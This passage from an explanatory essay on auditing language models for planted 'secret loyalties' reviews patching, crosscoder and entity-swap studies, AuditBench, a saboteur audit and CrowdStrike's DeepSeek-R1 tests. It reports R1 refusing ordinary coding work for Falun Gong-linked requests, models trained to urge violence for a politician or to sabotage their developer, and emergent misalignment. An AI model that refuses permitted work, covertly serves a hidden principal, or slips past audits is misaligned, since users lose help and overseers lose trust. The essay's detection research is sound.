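To find out whether the models use this information, Frank subtracted the average activations for control questions from those for sensitive ones, which gave a direction in activation space. Frank then ablated this direction, removing each activation's component along it while the model wrote its answers. The experiment covered Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini.

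Frank concludes that ablation removed censorship in all four and produced accurate answers in three. But when human raters judged a set of answers from several models, they rated 15 of 32 accurate without the intervention and 17 of 32 with it. Evasive answers fell from six to four. Differences of two answers could easily be due to chance.

Qwen3-8B, which Frank analyzed separately, changed more under ablation, but its answers did not improve. Of 96 answers, 39 percent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, 20 percent had the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. The direction apparently encoded knowledge of the events as well as whatever made the model withhold it.

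The evidence on refusals is also mixed. Frank reports that removing the political direction ended refusals in every model, while removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. But removing a direction drawn from a broader set of questions lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. A further check used ten prompts that had not been used to choose the strength of the intervention, but the model refused none of them even without the intervention, so the check could not have shown a reduction.

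A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), used patching to swap the activations of single attention heads between 120 sensitive prompts and their controls. It measured how likely the model was to give the answer it would have given to the control prompt. Copying the control activation of the strongest candidate head into the sensitive prompt closed 1.1 percent of the gap in Qwen3-8B, 3.4 percent in Phi-4-mini and 8.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Copying in the opposite direction had a smaller effect.

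A small effect inside the model may not change its answer. Human raters found that Phi-4-mini refused 33 of 33 harmful requests normally and 32 of 33 after an intervention on its candidate head. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. An auditor who finds a component that responds to company A should therefore check whether altering that component changes the advice users read.

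### A screen that shrank

The first of Frank's studies also includes a purely behavioral test that is close to an entity swap. It has 32 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, each matched to a similar question about another country. Questions about Tiananmen are paired with questions about Kent State, where the Ohio National Guard shot students in 1970, and questions about Xinjiang with questions about the American internment of Japanese Americans. Frank tested 46 models and compared how often each censored its answers to the two sets of questions.

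A first round with eight questions per side suggested that many models discriminated, some of them against the non-Chinese events. With 32 questions, most of these effects disappeared:

| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

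With eight questions, one changed answer moves the gap by 12.5 points. Of the 38 models that gave usable data in the larger round, 29 had gaps of 10 points or less. Only four had gaps above 20 points, including one American model, Amazon's Nova, at 38. Frank suggested that Nova's training data may explain its result but did not test this.

### Comparing features between models

Patching and probing require the auditor to know what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to find differences between models without that knowledge. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of two models from one list of features, each active on only a few texts. A feature is called shared if it helps reconstruct the activations of both models. Because ordinary crosscoders tend to make all features shared, the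 researchers reserved 5 percent of the features exclusively for each model. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations.

A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found features exclusive to Qwen, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a similar feature in DeepSeek's. The second result does not independently confirm the first, because DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B. The feature could have come from the two models' shared pretraining, or each company could have produced it in its own fine-tuning.

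The researchers tested the features by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they added the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Over 30 prompts, an AI judge found that steering changed how closely Qwen's answers followed the party's positions, while the corresponding change to Llama had almost no effect. Adding the feature on prompts about other countries also made Qwen bring up the party's views, so it was not a general propaganda feature.

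Steering shows that a direction can influence the answers, but not how much the model's ordinary behavior depends on it, because the researcher chooses the strength, which may be far greater than in any normal conversation. Qwen's truthful answer after subtraction is better evidence that it uses the feature, because subtraction removes something that may already be active. To measure how much of an asymmetry the feature causes, an auditor would have to patch it at its natural value, as in the merger example.

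A feature can also count as "exclusive" to one model when the other has the same information but represents it differently, as Llama may do with the Chinese government's views. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features captured no meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend using the method to find leads to check with other tests. The party feature appeared each time they retrained the crosscoder with a new random seed, but several narrower features did not.

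The researchers make no claim about whether explicit training or accidents of the data produced any of the features. The comparison that found the Qwen feature also found one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and steering with it made the model assert American superiority. Treating the Qwen feature alone as proof of deliberate political training would therefore imply that Meta trained Llama that way too.

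### What the base model adds

Finding a compact mediator that carries most of an asymmetry is no evidence of fine-tuning, because pretraining alone can produce one. Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2 models that had only been pretrained, and found gender bias concentrated in a few attention heads. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed almost no bias, so the bias came from ordinary pretraining text.

Frank argues that post-training teaches models how to act on sensitive content they already recognize. This is plausible, but he did not test the base versions of the censored models, so the timing is an inference.

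Patching can help identify the components that carry what fine-tuning added if the auditor copies activations between two models instead of two prompts. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same input and copied selected activations from the fine-tuned model into the base. In small models fine-tuned on general knowledge and on biomedical questions, five components accounted for more than 90 percent of the recoverable gain in the likelihood of the right answer.

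For the merger test, an auditor would do this once with A's name in the prompt and once with B's:

| | Accepts A | Accepts B | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| Base model with copied activations | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Fine-tuning added 18 points to the asymmetry, and the copied components restore 13 of them. This is a difference-in-differences with a location attached.

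The location may not be unique because, as Asiaee points out, another set of components may restore the gain equally well. The location also doesn't show what the training examples contained. Fine-tuning may only have trained the model to use information it already had, such as A's healthy finances. To check, the auditor can copy the same components with other financially healthy companies in the prompt. If those companies also gain about 13 points, fine-tuning has probably improved the model's use of financial facts. If only A gains, fine-tuning has changed something specific to A.

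### Knowledge of a company and a policy toward it

Activations at a company's name can encode facts about the company, associations with the sound of its name, and a tendency to favor it. Copying all of these activations into B's prompt transfers all three. A large indirect effect at the name may therefore show only that the activations identify which company the model is advising on.

The ending of a name may affect a model's answers even when the model has no information about the entity. Mo and colleagues invented drugs such as "dimicillin", and models often treated them as real antibiotics because of the ending. Patching showed that the ending alone accounted for much of the effect. For 206 of 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5-7B also relied mainly on the ending when choosing a definition, and for 157 it relied on the whole name. A model might likewise treat an unknown company as trustworthy because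 its name ends in "Biotech" or "Bank". An auditor can test this by giving an invented company the same ending as A.

It is harder to tell whether the preference for A comes from the model's knowledge of A or from a policy. The auditor can look for an intervention that removes the preference, then ask the model factual questions about A's products, debts and lawsuits. If the model still answers correctly, the preference was at least partly separate from the facts. If it now answers wrongly about what A makes, as when Qwen3-8B confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, the intervention has removed too much to separate the two. The auditor can get better evidence of a policy by patching the mediator in tasks where A's merits are irrelevant, such as translating a customer's complaint, and checking whether there is still an effect.

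Behavior alone can sometimes show that a model has the knowledge. GLM-Z1, another model in Frank's study, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English with accurate historical detail, including the most provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Ignorance can't explain those refusals, so the model must have learned to respond differently in Chinese. The difference between languages doesn't show whether it learned this in pretraining or fine-tuning.

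## Trying the test on models with a planted loyalty

Commercial models are poorly suited to checking whether the test works, because outsiders don't know how developers trained them. If an auditor concludes that somebody taught a model to favor company A, nobody outside the developer can tell whether the auditor is right, or count how often such conclusions are wrong. Researchers therefore plant a loyalty in a model themselves and then try to detect it. They also need clean models, with similar training but no planted loyalty.

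Running the test on models with a planted loyalty measures its detection rate, the share of affected models it flags, and running it on clean models measures its false-alarm rate, the share of unaffected models it flags. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which auditors otherwise have to guess.

### One politician and four substitutes

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician, whom they call A, in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encourages the user, even toward violence. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. In test conversations that met these conditions, each model showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. In similar conversations about eight other politicians, no model showed it more than 1 percent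 of the time. Changing the politician therefore reveals the loyalty clearly when an auditor already has the right kind of conversations.

Normally the auditor has to write those conversations. To see how well that works, Lamerton and Roger audited the 7-billion-parameter model knowing both its principal and its activation condition. The fixed prompts in this "static" audit either asked the model about its loyalty or supplied the beginning of an answer for it to continue. They then repeated the audit with four other politicians in A's place. The audit flagged the loyalty in 18 percent of responses for A and in 4 to 8 percent for the substitutes.

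With 50 responses per name, 18 percent is nine responses and 8 percent is four. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 23 percent of the time. A came first among the five names, which would happen one time in five even if the model had no loyalty to A. A separate audit by Petri, an AI agent that holds test conversations with a model, provides better support. Over 20 conversations per name, A stood out from the substitutes on three of four scoring scales. The auditor rarely detected the loyalty when it was given neither the principal nor the condition.

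Another model was less selective in its loyalty. It showed the behavior in 77 percent of the right conversations about A, but also in 19 percent of those about other politicians (hand checks suggest the second figure should be nearer 13). Politicians politically similar to A benefited most. One of them got the loyal treatment in 9 of 17 conversations, while the least affected politician got it in none of 11. A close match is usually the best control, but here it would also have received the loyal treatment, making the asymmetry look smaller. An auditor can guard against this by including some controls that are less similar to the suspect.

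### Loyal-looking answers from untrained models

Lamerton and Roger also had Petri audit the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty, and labeled the conversations by hand. When Petri was given full details of the principal and condition, it drew loyal-looking answers from the smallest original model in 70 percent of 20 conversations, and from the version with the planted loyalty in 40 percent. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.6, so a loyal-looking answer would count slightly against a loyalty. The samples are too small to support that conclusion, since the 95 percent intervals run from about 48 to 85 percent for the original model and from 22 to 61 percent for the trained one. But they do show that such answers can be common in a model that nobody trained to give them, perhaps because a small model just goes along with an insistent user.

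In the static audit, by contrast, none of the original models had any confirmed cases after the researchers checked the flagged answers by hand. With full knowledge, the trained 7-billion-parameter model had 20 confirmed cases in 150 responses. The false-alarm rate would have looked worse without the hand checks, because an AI judge had flagged 106 answers across all the models and only 71 of them showed the loyalty.

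A false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the combination of prompts, judge and model it was measured with. An auditor can't measure it with fixed questions and then assume it holds for long conversations led by an AI agent.

### An audit without a baseline

In July 2026 Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events, held a weekend hackathon on secret loyalties. The projects were small and done quickly, but they include some of the few entity swaps that anyone has tried on models with a planted loyalty.

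One participant audited a 7-billion-parameter model supplied by the organizers. The participant gave it business and legal scenarios about a target entity and a control entity, changing only the name. The model recommended strict economic measures and regulatory scrutiny for the control, but for the target it excused market concentration, softened its objections on compliance and suggested public relations strategies. The participant concluded that the model was biased toward the target.

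The published summary gives results only for this model. The model is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, so the obvious next step is to run the same scenarios on the base model and subtract its gap between the two entities from this model's gap. Without that comparison, the audit is evidence that the responses differ, but not of when the difference arose.

The audit can't be counted as a success either. In *sl-organism-a-7b*, the short description that accompanies the model, Alamerton asks participants to determine whether the model has a secret loyalty and deliberately gives no further detail. A double standard toward one entity could be a planted loyalty, an ordinary preference of Qwen's, or a side effect of training the model for some other purpose.

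### Six invented vendors

Another team avoided the problem of reputation by inventing six vendors of software for monitoring computer systems. It trained some versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favor one vendor, Quillory, and a matched control with no loyalty. A model with no preference would pick Quillory one time in six, or 16.7 percent of the time. The control picked it 17.2 percent of the time (bookxd, 2026, *c0_matched*), and one of the models with a planted loyalty picked it 59.3 percent of the time (bookxd, 2026, *r2_rep*). Because the answer is a vendor's name, a simple text search can grade it, which avoids the bias an AI judge could introduce.

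The control also produced a false alarm. The team edited one detail of each prompt, such as the user's industry, to see whether the change affected how often a model recommended Quillory. They trained three copies of the control with different random seeds. The edits should have made no difference in any of them, but one copy showed a statistically significant effect. The effect may have been real in that copy, because randomness in training can leave a model with a small preference that nobody planted, and McNemar's test doesn't account for that randomness. Three copies are too few to estimate how often this happens.

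The wording produced an even larger false signal. Adding a clause that hinted at one vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share by up to 41.5 percentage points in a model with no loyalty. That is about as much as the planted loyalty added to Quillory's share.

Keeping the text identical on both sides of a minimal pair doesn't prevent this, because a clause can fit one company but not the other. A reference model that had learned the same facts about the companies would respond to the clause in the same way, so subtracting its asymmetry would remove the effect. bookxd therefore recommends comparing the loyal models with the matched control instead of the original Qwen model, which wasn't trained on the invented vendors and can't respond to the hint.

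All of this comes from one base model, one fictional scenario and 59 prompts. A third hackathon project suggests that results for one principal may not carry over to another. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, by xero91, describes ten loyalties in a small Qwen model, each with a matched control. The training method was the same for all ten, but the highest detection rate without access to the model's internals ranged from 0.2 for two of the nation-states to 0.8 for one of the corporations. All the rates are multiples of 0.2, which suggests very few trials per loyalty, so much of the spread may be luck.

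### Finding a loyalty that nobody has named

An entity-swap test needs a principal that the model may be loyal to. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could test every plausible combination of principal and condition, but the number of conversations rises quickly. With 120 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 120,000 conversations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well an AI agent can find a hidden behavior with no suspect to start from. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 implanted behaviors. The behaviors range from constant flattery to a "subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests" in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then lists ten guesses about its behavior. An AI judge counts the investigation as a success if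 any of the ten is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of answers already begun for the model | 51.6% |
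| Chat, plus conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts one by one, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that inspect the model's activations helped with some of the easier models but were less useful overall. Steering models toward honesty hurt the agent's results because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

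These averages include behaviors that are much easier to find than a loyalty, such as flattery, which appears in almost every answer a flattering model gives. For the geopolitical loyalty, Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out the behavior at all. An entity-swap test can also miss it. An auditor who replaces Russia with another country in questions about cooking or tourism may well find no difference, because the implanted preference concerns policy discussions.

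One of the other behaviors shows how a search can find an entity to test with a swap. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when it made the model write users' messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then did an entity swap on the user's employer, comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

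AuditBench has no false-alarm rate, because all its models have an implanted behavior. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An agent that names ten behaviors gets full credit if one is correct, but an auditor who accused a developer of ten secret loyalties and was right about one would have made nine false accusations. To get a false-alarm rate, the researchers would have to include models without implanted behaviors and let the agent answer that it had found nothing.

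*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is a good result, but two clean models provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still pass both one time in four. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, an auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm.

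### Liking a principal and serving it

A model may speak well of company A in every context without doing more for A when more is at stake. 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a tool for detecting loyalties from inside a model, separates these tendencies with a regression over many two-way decisions:

y = α + β × m + γ × c

Here y is how strongly the model favors the option that helps the principal, m is the size of the principal's stake, and c is another feature of the decision that the regression adjusts for. The constant α measures how much the model favors the principal regardless of the stake. The slope β measures how much more the model favors the principal as the stake grows.

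Suppose the auditor writes three versions of the merger offer, worth $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to company A, and counts each tenfold increase as one unit of m. A model that merely likes A might favor it by 0.5 points in every version, so α is 0.5 and β is zero. A model that serves A's interests might favor it by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points, so α is zero and β is 0.4. The average asymmetries are 0.5 and 0.4, so an ordinary swap test would hardly distinguish the two models.

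The distinction matters because corpus skew should mostly produce liking. A positive slope would be closer to a secret loyalty, which is defined as a tendency to advance somebody's interests. It still wouldn't be proof, since good advisers also change their advice when more money is involved. The auditor would need to compare A's slope with those for similar companies and with that in a matched control, as *LoyalLens* does. 2vane found liking but no response to the stakes in the planted-loyalty models it tested. Those models may therefore be better stand-ins for a biased model than for one that pursues a principal's goals.

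*LoyalLens* also trains a probe to distinguish the activations of a loyal model from those of its matched control. The probe has an AUROC of 1.00, which means it ranks every example from the loyal model above every example from the control.

The probe's score of 1.00 is less impressive than it sounds, because any two models with different weights produce slightly different activations, and the probe may have learned to recognize the model rather than its loyalty. 2vane answers that the training data for the two models differed by only about 120 tokens, all in answers that favored the principal or stayed neutral, so nothing else could cause the separation. That is a good argument about the cause, but it doesn't settle what the probe detects, because two models whose training data differed by 120 tokens about gardening might also be perfectly separable. Testing a control pair like that, with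 no loyalty in either model, would show how much of the 1.00 is due to loyalty.

Two further results fit the idea that the probe detects a particular model. The probe works on prompts unrelated to the principal, and a probe trained for one principal fails on another. The method requires a matched control, so outsiders can rarely use it on a commercial model.

### How much a flag should change an auditor's mind

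The base rate determines how often a flagged model is really affected. The following figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 1 percent of models have a planted loyalty, and that an audit detects 70 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted loyalty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
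| No planted loyalty | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 565 flagged models, about 12 percent, have a planted loyalty, even though the flag has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises the probability of a loyalty twelvefold. The 5 percent false-positive rate has to cover the whole audit of a model, so an auditor who screens many names must first correct for the number of names.

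Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more loyalties. If the audit detected every planted loyalty but still had a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that have one would rise only to 17 percent. If it still detected 70 percent but cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the share would rise to 59 percent. Matched controls, fresh templates and a reference model help mainly by reducing false alarms.

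Repeating the audit helps only if its errors are independent. With independent errors, a second flag would raise the probability from 12 to about 66 percent. But if press coverage of company A affected the first answers, it would probably affect the answers to new questions about the company too. A test with different weaknesses, such as a comparison with the base model, would be a more useful second check.

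Other evidence can also change the starting probability. If a leaked document or a suspicious contract had already raised the probability of a loyalty to 20 percent, the same flag would raise it to 78 percent.

None of the published experiments provides the two rates needed for this calculation. The 18 percent in Lamerton and Roger's swap check is the share of one model's responses that revealed the loyalty, not the share of loyal models the audit would catch. With more prompts, the auditor might well identify that model with confidence. The 4 to 8 percent for the substitutes is how often a loyal model appeared loyal to the wrong person, but the calculation requires how often clean models appear loyal to anyone. Estimating either rate takes many separately trained models, with different principals.

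### Why results on planted models may not carry over

Planted models may be easier to audit than real cases. Researchers usually add one behavior to a finished model with a short round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model's internal representations, and they warn that behaviors that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. The training can also leave accidental traces. In the first version of AuditBench, some models kept writing after the end of their answer and made up the user's reply. This happened in 20.3 percent of the transcripts the researchers sampled, almost all from models with one kind of training. An auditor could have used this flaw to tell many of those models from clean ones without learning anything about their hidden behavior. The researchers traced it to an error in the training data,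 corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of investigations for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real secret loyalty would resemble.

In other respects, a planted loyalty may be harder to detect than a real one, or may barely exist. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty less reliably in conversations with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations, and the researchers note that a well-resourced attacker might produce a more dependable loyalty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used smaller versions of the AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed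 their planted behavior clearly in comparison with the original model. The model with the geopolitical loyalty was not one of them. If training fails to produce a clear behavior, an audit that finds nothing may be correct, although the benchmark would count it as a miss.

The same study shows that a method can detect planted behaviors yet reveal little about where a behavior came from. Kane and colleagues briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior in a hidden form learns it faster. The method distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original, but it also worked for behaviors that nobody is known to have planted. For example, one Qwen model's answers sometimes include false claims that it ran code. With 5 percent of its parameters free to change, the model reached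 64 percent of the level that full training produced for this behavior, and made no progress on two others that an earlier search had failed to find in it.

These trials may understate how often the test would raise false alarms on commercial models. Using invented vendors removes corpus skew, the main source of false alarms for real companies, so a false-alarm rate measured on Quillory is probably too low for Microsoft. The clean model is also usually either the original model or a control with no preference, while a commercial model has had much more fine-tuning and may have acquired preferences that nobody planned.

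The most informative clean model for a test of deliberate training would be one that favors company A by accident, like the one whose training data included A's customer-service transcripts. Researchers could build a few dozen such models, mix them with planted ones and ask auditors who don't know which is which to sort them. If the auditors flagged the accidental preferences as often as the planted ones, a flag would not help distinguish intent from accident (the likelihood ratio would be 1), however well the test separated both from a model with no preference.

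## Evidence that a fine-tuned behavior was intended

A model deliberately trained to favor company A can give the same answers as one that favors it by accident. Telling them apart takes evidence about what the developer's staff, or an intruder, knew and wanted. Two public cases from 2025 show what an investigation can establish without that evidence. In one, a Chinese model appeared to write worse code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. In the other, an American model looked up its owner's opinions before answering a political question.

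### Four origins of the same preference

In the example where A's advantage appeared during reinforcement learning, favoring A may have been the training target, meaning somebody wrote a reward that scored answers higher when they recommended A. It may also have been a foreseen by-product. For instance, the developer may have trained on A's customer-service transcripts to make the model polite, knowing that they would also make it warmer about A. If nobody expected that effect, it was an unforeseen generalization. Or a system prompt or a filter outside the model may produce the preference, in which case it isn't in the weights.

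A preference is plainly intended only if it was a training target. A developer who foresaw the preference and tolerated it bears some responsibility but did not set out to serve entity A, and Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty requires that somebody caused it intentionally. A system prompt always has an author, who may not have foreseen its effects.

Filters can greatly change behavior. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives safety results with and without a separate "risk control system". Adding the system cut the R1 model's rate of unsafe answers from more than 20 percent to about 10 percent and raised its refusal rate to around 25 percent.

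### Why the training stage does not settle intent

It is tempting to call a preference from pretraining accidental and one from fine-tuning deliberate. Neither follows.

Governments already shape pretraining text on a large scale. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for pretraining. They matched 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, to media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 percent. They then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's.

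The state wrote that text on purpose, but probably to influence human readers, and a developer who downloads it may not want to praise anyone. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have more reason to use their media to influence models, and a preference produced that way would be deliberate.

Fine-tuning can have effects that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

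A follow-up matters more for entity swaps, because the bad behavior appeared only with certain words. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in normal conversation, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. They also found that the educational examples had not been harmless, since GPT-4.1 misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from them.

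An auditor who swapped "road trip" for "fishing trip" would therefore find a repeatable difference that arose in fine-tuning, even though the training examples contained only recipes. If a company's name appeared throughout a batch of bad examples, it could become a cue in the same way.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study these effects as ordinary generalization from data, and uses similarity between representations to examine whether they are as surprising as they seem. If developers learn to predict these effects, they will find it harder to excuse a model's preference as unforeseen.

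### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes something close to an entity-swap test. The security company gave the R1 model 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, which could name a purpose ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no addition, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge scored the security of the code from 1 to 5, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored.

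CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them.

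Some readers took the report's findings as evidence of hostile intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the report highlighted "growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Congressman Darin LaHood told Politico it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren (2025) quotes LaHood's remark in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published by Lawfare, and calls it not entirely justified.

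### How strong the evidence for worse code is

If each rate rests on 250 independent answers (50 tasks, five answers each), the gap between 19 and 27.2 percent has a z-score, its size in standard errors, of

z = (0.272 − 0.190) ÷ √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2

where 0.231 is the share of vulnerable answers in the two groups together. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had planned this one comparison, but there were 120 versions to compare with the baseline. Correcting for that many comparisons requires a z of about 3.5.

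CrowdStrike says that several additions had statistically significant effects, but does not give their p-values or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about six such results among the 120 versions. The published lists imply that 72 of the versions mention Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the South China Sea disputes, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, so about three in five chance results would involve a subject sensitive to Beijing.

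The comparison also changed two things at once, because the Tibet prompt mentioned an industrial control system and the baseline did not. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on the research, which gives a closer control. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system and no place or group, 22.8 percent of answers contained flaws. If that figure comes from the same run, nearly half of the 8-point gap came from the control system, and only 4.4 points came from Tibet. The following calculations again assume 250 requests per condition:

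| Comparison | Rates | z |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws: control system in Tibet, against no addition | 27.2% and 19% | 2.2 |
| Flaws: control system in Tibet, against control system alone | 27.2% and 22.8% | 1.1 |
| Flaws: control system run by Islamic State, against control system alone | 42.1% and 22.8% | 3.6 |
| Refusals: Falun Gong, against no addition | 45% and about 0% | 12 |

(R1 refused 61 percent of requests for Islamic State, so the third row counts only the 98 or so answers that would remain.)

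CrowdStrike has the data to compare the answers task by task, which could strengthen or weaken the Tibet result. Suppose half of the variation between answers comes from the task. If the longer prompt raised the risk equally on every task, pairing the answers by task would raise z from 2.2 to about 3.1. If a task's risk under one prompt were unrelated to its risk under the other, z would fall to about 1.3. Even with an equal increase on every task, z would reach 3.5 only if tasks accounted for more than about 60 percent of the variation.

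A planned comparison would help more. CrowdStrike could have announced beforehand that it would compare all 72 politically sensitive versions with the twelve that say "based in the USA". This would replace 120 tests with one, comparing 18,000 answers with 3,000. If the answers were independent, this test could detect a gap of less than 2 points. The true uncertainty would be larger because all the answers come from the same 50 tasks, but a consistent effect across those tasks would be much better evidence than one striking prompt.

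Uren makes a related complaint, that the report "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". The report gives a rate for control systems in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other contexts, and Uren assumes those were not as bad. The complaint is fair, though it doesn't show that the other rates were normal. Publishing all 121 rates would address the complaint.

The judge, which was wrong about 9 percent of the time, could also have caused part of the 8-point gap. Code written for a Tibetan organization may contain the word "Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not describe removing such words before grading.

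In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to replicate CrowdStrike's result with two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, collecting five answers per task in each condition, and found no noticeable difference. But with 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a gap like CrowdStrike's only a little over a quarter of the time. The AI judge also rated 85 percent of R1's code vulnerable without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A more informative attempt used 282 prompts and graded the code by automatic analysis instead of an AI judge, and it also found no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security.

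### What the refusals show

The refusal result does not have these statistical problems. According to the Post, R1 refused outright only for Falun Gong and Islamic State. Even if the five answers to each task were always identical, leaving only 50 independent ones, the z statistic for Falun Gong would be 5.4, well above the corrected threshold. Refusals are also much easier to recognize than insecure code.

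R1's written reasoning provides further evidence. R1 often planned the task in detail, sometimes with snippets of code, and then replied only that it couldn't assist. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping "might be against policies". Since no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concludes that the weights produce the refusal, and calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

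That makes fine-tuning a likely origin, particularly as DeepSeek's models also censor political questions about China. But the evidence does not show that DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse ordinary programming work. DeepSeek may have trained it to avoid discussing Falun Gong, and the refusals may have spread to any request that mentions the group. The refusal rate may also depend heavily on the task. In gersonkroiz's tests on realistic software problems, R1 kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and refused only when the prompt mentioned a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

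### Explanations for the insecure code

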